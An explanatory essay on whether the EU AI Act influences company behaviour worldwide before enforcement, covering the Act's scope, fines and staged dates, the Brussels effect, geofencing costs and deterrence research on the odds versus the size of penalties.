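# Does unenforced AI law still shape global industry behavior?

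## What the AI Act requires, whom it reaches and what counts as unenforced

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, adopted it in 2024, and it came into force on 1 August that year. Lawyers call it a horizontal regulation, meaning one law for a technology across all sectors instead of separate rules for medicine, banking and so on. Its duties begin to apply in stages, and the last large group applies from August 2028.

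The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), handles some of the enforcement. By early December 2026 it had announced no fines. In late August, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* reported that the office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December, described formal letters asking model makers for information, which fall well short of penalties.

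Yet companies far from Europe already cite the Act as a reason for what they do. Axios reports that Anthropic will watermark text written by future Claude models to comply with the Act. OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data under it. There are two obvious explanations. One is market access, the right to sell in a jurisdiction, which a company could lose by breaking the rules there. The other is the expected penalty, which is the chance that a regulator catches and sanctions a company multiplied by the size of the sanction. Telling these explanations apart takes care, partly because "unenforced" covers several different situations and partly because the Act is less uniform than its name suggests.

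### What the Act requires

The Act covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is, roughly, software that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can be used for many tasks, like the models behind chatbots. A model becomes part of a system once somebody adds other components, such as a user interface, so GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The duties fall mainly on providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work.

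The duties for AI systems depend on their risk. The highest category is prohibited practices, and no company may sell or use systems for them in the EU. The European Commission's list includes certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring, scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and using software to read employees' or students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 December 2026 the list has also included systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

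Companies may sell high-risk systems that meet the Act's heaviest requirements. A system is high-risk if it serves a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device (Annex I). Before the system reaches the market, its provider must set up risk management, control data quality, build in logging and human oversight, write instructions for deployers and register the system in an EU database. This work is expensive and slow, and much of it concerns how a company builds a product rather than what it publishes about the product.

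The transparency duties are lighter and affect far more people. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini summarises them, chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-detectable form, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features.

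All other AI systems are free of these requirements. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that they would make up 85% of the total. A company abroad may therefore sell software in Europe for years without being subject to any of the Act's serious duties.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model counts as posing systemic risk if it reaches a defined level of capability or the Commission designates it. Its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show compliance, but those that do not sign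 it must show compliance another way.

### Companies outside the EU

Under Article 2, the Act can apply to a company wherever it has its headquarters. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*, it covers foreign providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if the system's output is used in the Union.

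A Toronto company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants to a firm in Milan is selling on the EU market, so it is a provider under the Act, as an Italian company would be. If a recruitment agency in Bangalore runs such a tool on its own servers and sends the Milan firm only the ranked list of names, it has sold no AI in Europe. The Act still covers the agency, because a European firm uses the output. This rule about output applies only to AI systems. A company that makes a general-purpose model comes under the model duties by placing the model on the EU market, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do. The high-risk duties that would matter most to the Toronto company and the Bangalore agency do not apply yet.

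The Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, systems and models used only for scientific research, and research and testing before a product reaches the market, though it does cover tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency duties.

Article 2 does not oblige the Toronto company to treat its customers in Canada the way it treats the one in Milan. The company could add logging and human oversight to the Italian version, leave the Canadian one as it was, and still meet the law's requirements, as long as nobody in the Union used the Canadian version's output. If products sold in Canada also follow European rules, the reason is something other than legal obligation.

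### Dates and maximum fines

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which, among other changes, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by a year or more. The table lists the current dates, taken from the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the maximum fines, taken from the consolidated articles in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

| Duties | Apply from | Maximum fine |
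|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 (the two newest bans: 2 December 2026) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 (models on the market before then: 2 August 2027) | €15 million or 3%, with no fines possible before 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 (machine-readable marking for systems already on the market: 2 December 2026) | €15 million or 3% |
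| High-risk systems in sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

For a large company, the maximum fine is the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, both for the bans (€35 million or 7%) and for the other duties (€15 million or 3%). A firm with €100 billion in sales could in theory be fined €3 billion over its models and €7 billion over a prohibited practice. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower figure, so a start-up with €10 million in sales risks at most €300,000 for breaking the transparency rules. The percentage applies to worldwide turnover, so sales outside Europe can raise the maximum fine even though the duties apply to the European product.

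These are maximum fines, and a regulator has to justify the amount it sets by the gravity and length of the breach, the number of people affected, and whether the company cooperated. The Commission can fine model providers only for intentional or negligent breaches, and it must consider any commitments they made under a code of practice when it sets the amount. Signing the code may therefore lower a future fine, so a company that presents its signature as a matter of principle may also have a financial motive.

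The Omnibus added daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company obey an order or submit to an inspection. These apply to systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, such as a chatbot from the same company as the model behind it. For the firm with €100 billion in annual turnover, they could reach nearly €14 million a day. In serious cases the AI Office can also request that a provider restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the market. Withdrawal is both a penalty and a loss of market access, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart in such cases. They are easier to distinguish in ordinary cases, where a company that breaches the Act might be fined, or face no penalty, and continue selling.

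### Four meanings of "unenforced"

People call the AI Act unenforced in at least four situations, and a change in company behavior is evidence of something different in each.

Some duties are law but do not bind anyone yet. The main ones are the high-risk requirements, which the EU postponed when technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies face no penalty for ignoring them today. A company that adapts now may be preparing for them to take effect in 2027 or 2028, responding to customers who want assurance early, or making changes it wanted anyway.

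From 2 August 2025, the AI Act's model duties bound every provider of a newly released general-purpose model, but the article on fines did not apply for another year. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission also could not investigate or order corrections until then. Nobody else could step in, because the Commission alone enforces the model rules. That year is the closest the Act has come to producing a natural experiment, since companies had legal obligations but no regulator could act on a breach. The experiment is imperfect because everybody knew when the powers would arrive, and a company might have complied in 2025 to avoid being caught out in 2026.

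Other duties are in force and carry fines, but some countries may have no authority to impose them. National authorities enforce the bans and the transparency rules for most AI systems, and member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate these authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found that only eight of the 27 member states had a contact point on the Commission's list by March 2026. By the summer, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still listed only eight, three of them awaiting a final national decision, and neither Germany nor France was among them. Some of the missing governments may have chosen an authority and not yet told the Commission. Still, a firm whose chatbot runs on another company's model could reasonably have estimated that its chance of being fined that summer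 was close to zero in much of the Union.

Model providers are now in the last situation. The Commission has had its full powers over them since 2 August 2026 and has not announced a decision against any of them. The companies may be complying, the AI Office may be building cases slowly, or it may be unwilling to confront them, and four months is too short a time to tell which. But the expected penalty, which was zero by law before August, is now an unknown probability multiplied by a very large sum.

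A single company can be in several of these situations at once. A developer may have no obligations for a 2024 model until August 2027, while the AI Office could already fine it over a newer one. A customer that builds a hiring tool on the newer model has no high-risk duties until December 2027. A claim such as "OpenAI complies with the AI Act" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the duty and the date.

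### The Brussels effect and the GDPR

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, and it takes two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies apply the rules abroad. For example, a firm that has to label AI-generated images in Lisbon also labels them in Lagos, though no Nigerian law requires it. In the *de jure* form, foreign legislatures pass laws modeled on the European one. The two can reinforce each other, since a company that already follows the rules at home has less reason to lobby against them, but a country can also copy a law that its companies ignore. In the opposite pattern, the Brussels shield, companies follow EU rules only for users in the EU, so the firm labels its images in Lisbon but not in Lagos.

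The AI Act is too new to show by itself which pattern will win, so most of the evidence has to come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 25 May 2018. The GDPR resembles the AI Act in the two ways that matter most here, its reach and its fines. It covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there, and its maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also has more than eight years of history, long enough for researchers to compare what companies did before the law, after it, and after regulators began to act. However, the two laws are enforced differently. A data protection authority in each member state enforces the GDPR, whereas the Commission alone polices general-purpose models under the AI Act. The GDPR also had a two-year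 wait before it applied, followed by a long period in which regulators had powers but made few large decisions. It never had a year like the one from August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were binding but the Commission had no power to enforce them.

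## How access to a market spreads its rules

The best-known explanation of why companies apply European rules abroad comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who named the pattern in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and published a book of the same title in 2020. She built on the idea of the California effect. California often sets stricter product standards than other states, and a manufacturer that wants to sell there may find it cheaper to build everything to the Californian standard than to run two production lines. Bradford argued that the EU has this kind of influence over the world economy, and she tried to specify the conditions under which it does.

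Bradford's answer is a set of five conditions. She called them cumulative in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about the book (Bradford, 2021), so a jurisdiction must meet all five to expect its rules to spread this way.

### Bradford's five conditions

A jurisdiction needs a large market, because companies will put up with more to sell in one. How much they will accept depends on the market's size relative to their other markets. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gives the example of an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers with a strong European business adapted to it. In AI, the EU is a big customer but not a dominant one. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, estimate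 its share of the world market at 15% or more, from rough figures for AI spending, software sales and GDP.

The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write rules and enforce them. Bradford considers the authority to impose sanctions an important part of this capacity, and she adds that a jurisdiction can force companies to adjust only if it can shut out those that refuse. When she writes that "market forces alone are sufficient" to turn European standards into global ones, she means that the EU does not need treaties or the cooperation of foreign governments. It still needs a regulator at home that can punish a company for selling in Europe and ignoring the rules.

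The idea of regulatory capacity draws on *Even Giants Need a Club* (2005), by the political scientists David Bach and Abraham Newman. They argued that the size of a market determines how much there is to lose by resisting its rules, while the likelihood of that loss depends on whether the regulator can credibly detect and punish violations. They treat capacity as the product of expertise, coherence (whether one body clearly has responsibility) and the legal power to sanction, so a regulator with excellent staff and a clear mandate but no power to punish has zero capacity.

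Bach and Newman's evidence includes the history of securities regulation. Between 1983 and 1991 American stock markets went from almost five times the size of the main European ones to less than twice their size, yet in the early 1990s the United States was still turning down European demands. Europe began to win concessions only around 2000, when American markets were about two and a half times as large. They trace the earlier American dominance to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose powers to investigate and enforce had been growing for decades. The cases are few and concern the behavior of governments more than companies, but they do count against market size as the whole explanation.

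In Bradford's theory, a big market spreads its rules only if it also has the capacity to enforce them. If nobody could ever enforce an EU law, the theory would give companies no reason to follow it anywhere, including in Europe. The theory is much less definite about how much enforcement a company has to see. A regulator might need to bring several large cases, or it might be enough that everybody knows it could. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish sanctioning authority, which a parliament can create quickly by providing for fines and orders in a law, from sanctioning capacity, which is the people and money to find violations.

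A jurisdiction with regulatory capacity also needs the political will to write strict rules. Companies that face several standards tend to follow the strictest, so a lenient jurisdiction's rules don't spread. According to Bradford, the United States led on consumer and environmental rules until the 1980s, and European firms adjusted to American standards. If one country is stricter on some points and another on others, a company that wants a single product may follow a combination of rules stricter than either country's law.

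The rules also have to apply to something that cannot easily move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Consumers are the standard example, because few people emigrate to avoid a rule about products such as cosmetics. Capital moves more easily, so if the EU taxed financial transactions heavily, traders could take their business to another financial centre.

These four conditions lead a company to obey European rules in Europe. It obeys them elsewhere only if its product or conduct is also non-divisible, meaning that the company cannot vary it by market or would lose money by doing so. In the 2021 interview, Bradford said that this condition is the most important one for the theory's analysis. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. When the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the American authorities had already cleared it, but two companies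 cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. More often the obstacle is cost. After the EU passed REACH, its law on chemicals, Dow Chemical announced that all its production would comply, wherever it was sold. American farmers could grow genetically modified crops for home and other varieties for Europe, but they would need separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping containers, so some decided to grow only what the EU had approved.

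Companies can easily vary other products and policies by market. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and a company can give its French staff French holidays without giving them to its American staff. Bradford also lists car emissions, which many people cite as the classic example of the California effect, as divisible because manufacturers fit different technology to meet different national limits.

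### A company with three lawful options

A hypothetical software company in Seoul sells worldwide. The EU limits how long it may keep customers' records, and no other country does. Rebuilding the system for European customers costs €2 million. Treating all other customers the same way costs another €3 million, partly because the company loses old records that had value. If it applies the rule only in Europe, it has to run two versions, with separate databases and a reliable way to identify European customers. This differentiation cost is €4 million. The European business earns €50 million in profit over the same period.

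The company can comply everywhere for €5 million, comply only in Europe for €6 million, or leave Europe and lose €50 million. It could also stay and ignore the rule, but that is unlawful and its cost depends on the expected penalty. The company complies everywhere because extending the rule beyond Europe costs €3 million, while running a separate version costs €4 million. The €2 million for complying in Europe does not affect this choice, since the company pays it either way.

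The table shows what happens as differentiation gets cheaper and everything else stays the same.

| Differentiation cost | Comply everywhere | Comply in Europe only | Leave Europe | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4 million | €5 million | €6 million | €50 million | Comply everywhere |
| €3 million | €5 million | €5 million | €50 million | Tie |
| €1 million | €5 million | €3 million | €50 million | Comply in Europe only |

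Below €3 million, the company geofences, applying the rule only to users in Europe. This outcome is called the Brussels shield. Raising the European profit from €50 million to €500 million would not change any of the results. The size of the European market explains why the company complies there, but very little about how it treats customers elsewhere.

If the company's European profit were only €4 million, it would leave rather than pay €5 million or €6 million to stay. If differentiation cost only €1 million, geofencing would cost €3 million in total and the company would stay. Cheap geofencing therefore keeps some firms in Europe that would otherwise leave, but it also stops the rule from spreading.

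According to Siegmann and Anderljung, making separate versions of a product for different markets is expensive when the versions have to diverge early in development, which they call early forking, and cheap when the change is superficial. Tesla, for example, reduced what its Autopilot could do in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. The cost of extending a rule to other markets depends on whether compliance is mostly a one-off expense or grows with the number of users. Software usually costs a lot to build and little to distribute, which favors one version for everybody. But content moderation gets more expensive as a platform gains users and needs more moderators, so a company with most of its users outside Europe could face a very large bill for extending a European standard to them.

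Strict enforcement also makes geofencing more expensive, because a company that is likely to be caught treating Europeans as foreigners will pay for better checks on where its users are. Suppose the company in Seoul could run two versions for €2.5 million under a lax regulator but €3.5 million under a strict one. Stricter enforcement inside Europe would then be enough to make it comply everywhere. This effect may be small, though. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of sorting users to be low for AI products, since checking an IP address or app store would probably be enough.

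### Companies that could geofence and choose not to

Some companies apply a strict rule everywhere even though limiting it to Europe would be cheap. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, argues that lawyers should distinguish these companies from those that comply globally because differentiation is costly. A firm may extend a rule because customers elsewhere will pay for the better product, or because it wants to look responsible. Bad publicity can have the same effect. Critics have attacked Nestlé, for example, for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and a technology company might expect similar criticism if it visibly protected Europeans better than everyone else.

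If the company in Seoul had a differentiation cost of €1 million, it would normally geofence. But if customers outside Europe would pay €3.5 million more in total for a service that deletes their records sooner, extending the rule to them, which costs €3 million, would earn the company €0.5 million. Complying everywhere would then have a net cost of €1.5 million, compared with €3 million for complying only in Europe. The company would choose global compliance even if differentiation were free, but to an outsider its behavior would look the same as that of the company with the €4 million differentiation cost.

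If software for sorting users improved, the company that complies globally because of cost would stop, but the company whose customers want the rule would continue. The second company would stop if its customers lost interest or a rival won them over with a cheaper, laxer service.

Frankenreiter's main concern is fairness to people outside the jurisdiction with the stricter law. In his example, a manufacturer sells widgets in two countries, one of which bans plastic widgets. Customers in the other country prefer cheap plastic to expensive steel. If the manufacturer cannot make both economically, those customers get steel because of a law they had no part in making. This concern does not arise when a company extends a standard because foreign customers will pay for it.

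The distinction also matters for testing Bradford's theory. She includes the wish for a uniform global brand among the reasons for non-divisibility. But if "non-divisible" covers every company that prefers to do the same thing everywhere, any company that applies a rule worldwide meets the condition by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. Evidence could disprove a version based only on the cost of treating markets differently. In 2014 Bradford used Google as an example of technical non-divisibility, saying it had difficulty isolating its European data, though she allowed that new technology might remove such obstacles. Frankenreiter thinks online services can often separate their users, and his own data on privacy policies led him to doubt that cost explains much global compliance with the GDPR.

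### Other routes by which a European rule travels

A company outside Europe may follow a European rule because its own legislature copied it, not because the company wants access to the European market. A Brazilian firm with no European customers that obeys a Brazilian law modeled on the GDPR is responding to the Brazilian regulator, and it would keep doing so if the EU never fined anyone. This *de jure* spread can grow out of the *de facto* kind, when exporters that already meet the European standard lobby at home to impose it on their local competitors. According to Frankenreiter, the political scientist David Vogel, whose work popularized the term "California effect", was describing this kind of lobbying, not carmakers voluntarily building one car for every state. There is little evidence that such lobbying has spread EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung found it demonstrated for only one,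 an environmental management scheme. Governments can also copy a European law because they think it is good, or because the EU asks for it in trade talks.

Rules also spread through voluntary standards. European product safety rules have influenced the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards companies use worldwide, so a manufacturer may adopt a European requirement without knowing where it came from. The EU also promotes its own voluntary codes. Google and Facebook applied its code of conduct on illegal hate speech worldwide, which Siegmann and Anderljung attribute partly to the small number of firms involved. When a few large companies all adopt the same code, none puts itself at a disadvantage to the others.

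Market access can also spread rules indirectly, through business customers. For example, a firm in Nairobi might label data for a French maker of medical devices. European law binds the French company, which writes the requirements into its contract, and the Nairobi firm follows them to keep the work. This lasts only as long as the French company takes the law seriously, so weak enforcement in France would eventually weaken compliance in Kenya.

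To tell these routes apart, one has to know whether the company sells in Europe, whether its home country has a similar law, when it changed its conduct, and whether a customer asked for the change. A company's statement in a press release that it "complies with EU standards globally" provides none of this information.

### European users and no European assets

A Texas company that runs a free photo-editing app might have millions of European users but no office, staff or bank account in the EU, and earn its income from American advertisers. Most of Bradford's conditions would hold, since the market is large, the rules are strict, the users are staying where they are, and one worldwide version may well be cheapest. The weak point is regulatory capacity, because a European authority can announce a fine but the company has nothing in Europe to seize. Frankenreiter calls this a factual barrier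 to regulation. Treaties on judicial assistance sometimes help, but a country can usually refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that conflicts with its own fundamental values.

If a big market alone were enough, this company would comply. Under Bradford's theory it has no particular reason to, so if it did, it would have to have another motive, such as a plan to open a European office or to sell itself to a company that has one. The example also shows that capacity varies by company. Bach and Newman score it by jurisdiction and industry, but the same authority may have great power over Google, which has its European headquarters in Dublin, and almost none over the app from Texas.

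Besides imposing fines, however, regulators can shut a company out of a market even if it owns nothing there. Customs officers in Rotterdam can stop a container of toys no matter who made them. To block an app, the regulator would have to act through businesses within its reach, such as the app stores. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the authorities that police EU product law can order intermediaries to stop offering certain products. If the company in Texas takes that threat seriously, it has European income to lose and faces the same three lawful options as the company in Seoul. If it doesn't, it expects to keep that income whether or not it complies, so compliance is only an expense.

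Some companies would lose little if they were excluded from a market. European governments have harshly criticized Clearview AI, an American firm that provides face recognition to U.S. law enforcement agencies, for avoiding GDPR requirements. The Europeans whose faces it collects are not its customers, so losing access to the European market would cost it very little.

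## How the threat of a penalty works before any penalty

The hypothetical company in Seoul has three lawful responses to a European limit on keeping customers' records, and the cheapest is to comply everywhere for €5 million. It can also stay in Europe and ignore the rule, which costs nothing unless a regulator acts. To compare that option with the others, the company has to estimate how likely a fine is and how large it would be.

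### Adding the unlawful option

Suppose the company has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and the law sets a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, as the AI Act does for most of its duties. The maximum fine is then €300 million. If the company thinks it has a 1% chance of receiving that fine, ignoring the rule has an expected cost of €3 million and is the cheapest choice. At 2%, the expected cost is €6 million, and complying everywhere is cheaper.

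| Chance of the maximum fine | Ignore the rule | Comply everywhere | Comply in Europe only | Leave Europe | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €5 million | €6 million | €50 million | Ignore |
| 1% | €3 million | €5 million | €6 million | €50 million | Ignore |
| 2% | €6 million | €5 million | €6 million | €50 million | Comply everywhere |

The company switches to compliance when the chance of being fined reaches one in sixty, or about 1.7%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the company expects a fine of €30 million, the chance has to reach about 17% before compliance is cheaper.

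These figures assume that the regulator can collect. A company with no assets in Europe could respond to a €300 million fine by leaving the market and giving up only €50 million in profit. It would comply only if it put the chance of a fine above 10%. If its European profit were €500 million, it would rather pay the fine than leave, and the threshold would fall back to 1.7%. European profit therefore strongly affects whether the company obeys the law, though it made no difference to how the company treated customers elsewhere. The company's expected penalty depends on both the value of access to the European market and the chance of enforcement, and it is zero if either is zero.

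The threshold also depends on what compliance costs. If a missing privacy notice could bring the €300 million fine and writing one costs €50,000, a one-in-6,000 chance of the fine justifies writing it. A barely enforced law can therefore produce a lot of paper compliance, meaning changes in policies, notices and disclosures, without changing companies' conduct.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to India's data protection law. Compliance costs a firm 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), the maximum fine is 250 crore, and reputational damage adds 100 crore. The firm complies if the chance of both a breach and a sanction is above 2.9%. The text concludes that the fines are big enough and that the regulator's ability to detect breaches is the weak point. That is plausible, but the 2.9% assumes the maximum fine and an invented figure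 for reputational damage. Without the reputational damage, the threshold is 4%.

Detection is only the first stage. Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of noticing the breach, a 50% chance of then opening a case and a 40% chance of ending that case with a fine, which has a 50% chance of surviving appeal. The overall chance of a fine that stands is 2%. If any one of these chances halves, the total falls to 1% and the company in Seoul goes back to ignoring the rule. Collection can also take a long time. Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* reported that Ireland's data protection authority had imposed more than €4 billion in fines on large technology companies, which had paid about €20 million.

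### Whether the odds or the size matters more

This way of thinking comes mainly from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice, in which people compare what they expect to gain from an offence with what they could gain by doing something else. In Becker's notation, an offender who gains Y and faces a probability p of a punishment equivalent to losing f has an expected utility of p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U is the value the offender places on an amount of money.

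An offender who cares only about the average result expects Y − pf, which is the calculation the company in Seoul made. Doubling the odds of a fine then deters as much as doubling the fine. An offender who dislikes risk responds more to the size of the fine, and one who enjoys risk responds more to the odds. Judges had long said that certainty of punishment matters more than severity, and Becker pointed out that in his model this would mean offenders enjoy risk.

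His model also implies that if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy for a government is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Raising a fine costs almost nothing, while catching more offenders takes staff and money. The AI Act resembles that policy, with very high maximum fines and few national authorities on the Commission's list, though probably more because governments have been slow than by design. Becker also recognized that the policy could fail because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, so a higher maximum can lower the odds of conviction. A regulator that expects years of litigation over a billion-euro fine might hesitate in the same way.

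Later research mostly favors certainty over severity, at least for street crime. In *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. One study he relies on found that much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. Part of his explanation is that people can lose friends, jobs and standing through arrest alone, before any court sentences them. A company can suffer something similar when a regulator announces a case against it. But companies do not go to prison, and they can hire lawyers to estimate the odds, so evidence on street crime applies to them only loosely.

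Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, studied wastewater from 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. Where enforcement was already strong, raising either the likelihood or the size of penalties reduced pollution, and likelihood had the larger effect. Where enforcement was weak, increases in either were associated with more pollution. Raising the likelihood of penalties also worked better when penalties were larger, and vice versa. Their explanation for the weak-enforcement result is that some managers comply partly because they think it is right, and a small penalty can lead them to treat compliance as a financial decision instead. If AI companies behave this way, a few token fines could lead to less compliance than no fines.

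Not all the evidence suggests that the likelihood of a fine matters more than its size. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* reports that American environmental managers were equally sensitive to both when choosing between hypothetical scenarios. But these were only stated choices, and the managers were given the odds, which they would have to guess in practice.

### How one fine changes other companies' estimates

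Nobody publishes the odds of a fine, so companies infer them from what regulators do. Say the company in Seoul thinks its regulator is either strict, and would fine 10% of the companies that break the rule, or passive, and would fine 0.5%. The company thinks the regulator has only a 5% chance of being strict, so it estimates its own chance of being fined at just under 1% and ignores the rule.

Then the regulator fines a rival for the same breach. A strict regulator was 20 times as likely as a lenient one to do that, so the company now puts the chance that it faces a strict one at about 51%, and its estimate of its own risk of a fine rises to 5.4%. With a €300 million fine, the expected penalty goes from about €3 million to €16 million, and the company complies, although the law is the same and nobody has contacted it. But if it later learns of 30 similar breaches that went unpunished, its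 estimate of the risk falls back to about 1%.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, found this pattern among 217 American pulp and paper mills. They linked monthly pollution reports from 1990 to 1996 to earlier fines and inspections, and controlled for differences between plants and for regulators' habit of inspecting the worst offenders more often. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbors, so nearly all of the effect came through the regulator's reputation. In the second year the reputation effect shrank to 27%.

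The regulators in that sample recorded 423 violations and imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation. That seems too little to change how a paper mill operates. Either the managers overestimated their risk or a fine harmed them well beyond the amount charged, for example through bad publicity and a worse relationship with the regulator. The mills also had to report their own emissions every month, so detection was almost automatic and only the sanction was in doubt. A breach of the AI Act can be much harder to see, so other companies may learn less from a fine.

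Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 233 American facilities in industries where the Environmental Protection Agency had recently publicized a serious penalty. Only 42% of respondents recognized the case. Although 89% remembered some fine against another company, most of those who guessed the penalty in the publicized case were too low by a factor of ten. Even so, 63% said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act, and about a third had bought or changed equipment.

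In Becker's model, those companies should have acted because they saw a higher risk. Thornton and colleagues found little sign of that, because managers who knew about more cases generally did not think detection or punishment more likely. They suggest that most companies already meant to comply, and that a penalty against someone else reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that competitors were not getting away with cheating. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, reached a similar view from interviews in the chemical and electroplating industries, where years of steady inspection and enforcement mattered far more to managers than individual cases.

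The two bodies of work can both be right. Shimshack and Ward measured what mills did, and managers may react to a fine without changing their estimate of the risk. The difference matters more for a law with no penalties, since fines can remind companies only of duties they already take seriously. The handful of firms that build the largest AI models have legal departments that will read every decision by the AI Office, so the ignorance that Thornton and colleagues found is more likely among the thousands of smaller firms that use AI systems.

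### The signals a regulator can send

A regulator has several ways to change companies' estimates before it fines anyone. In rough order of strength, they are:

1. Guidance on how the regulator reads the law. Companies learn what counts as a breach and very little about the odds. Guidance can even reduce the expected penalty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that regulators often go easier on a firm that followed their guidance, which softens an absolute duty into something closer to due diligence.
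2. Requests for information. The recipient learns that somebody is looking at it, and it can no longer stay silent for free. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces it, the Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. Rivals may never hear about a request, because regulators often keep them confidential.
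3. A formal case against a named company. This is the first step that always counts as visible enforcement, meaning a public act by a regulator or court against a named company. Competitors find out which conduct the regulator will spend its staff on.
4. An order to change something. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and refusing is again punishable by a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, so a company has a chance to give way before any order.
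5. A fine, which lets other companies put a figure on the risk.
6. Removal of the product from the market.

Either removal from the EU market or a fine can be the larger threat, depending on the company. The company in Seoul would lose €50 million by leaving Europe and €300 million from a maximum fine, so removal is the smaller threat for it. But a company that makes a quarter of its sales in the EU at a 20% profit margin earns a yearly profit there equal to 5% of its total turnover. After about seven months, exclusion would cost it more than a 3% fine.

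Formal orders may also deserve a lower place. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect on compliance from orders and notices that carried no fine. But those were mostly paperwork, while an order to change a model that millions of Europeans use could be very expensive.

Publicity about one employer's penalty can improve compliance at others. In 2009 OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about facilities whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to compare otherwise similar cases and estimated that one press release improved other facilities' compliance as much as 210 inspections. The evidence suggested that employers feared their workers' reaction. AI companies compete hard for staff, so they may worry about this too, though an engineer is less likely to leave over a missing document than a builder is over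 an unsafe scaffold.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of corporate crime. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect at the company level. Regulatory policies such as regular inspections did, though not consistently, and combinations of measures worked most reliably.

### Costs that need no regulator

A company that ignores the law may face consequences, such as private lawsuits, even if no regulator acts. The AI Act makes some of these lawsuits easier. Once the high-risk duties apply, providers and deployers must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes these logs as evidence that claimants previously lacked. A rejected job applicant who sues over a hiring tool could ask for the record of how it scored her, but if she waits a year, the company may already have deleted it.

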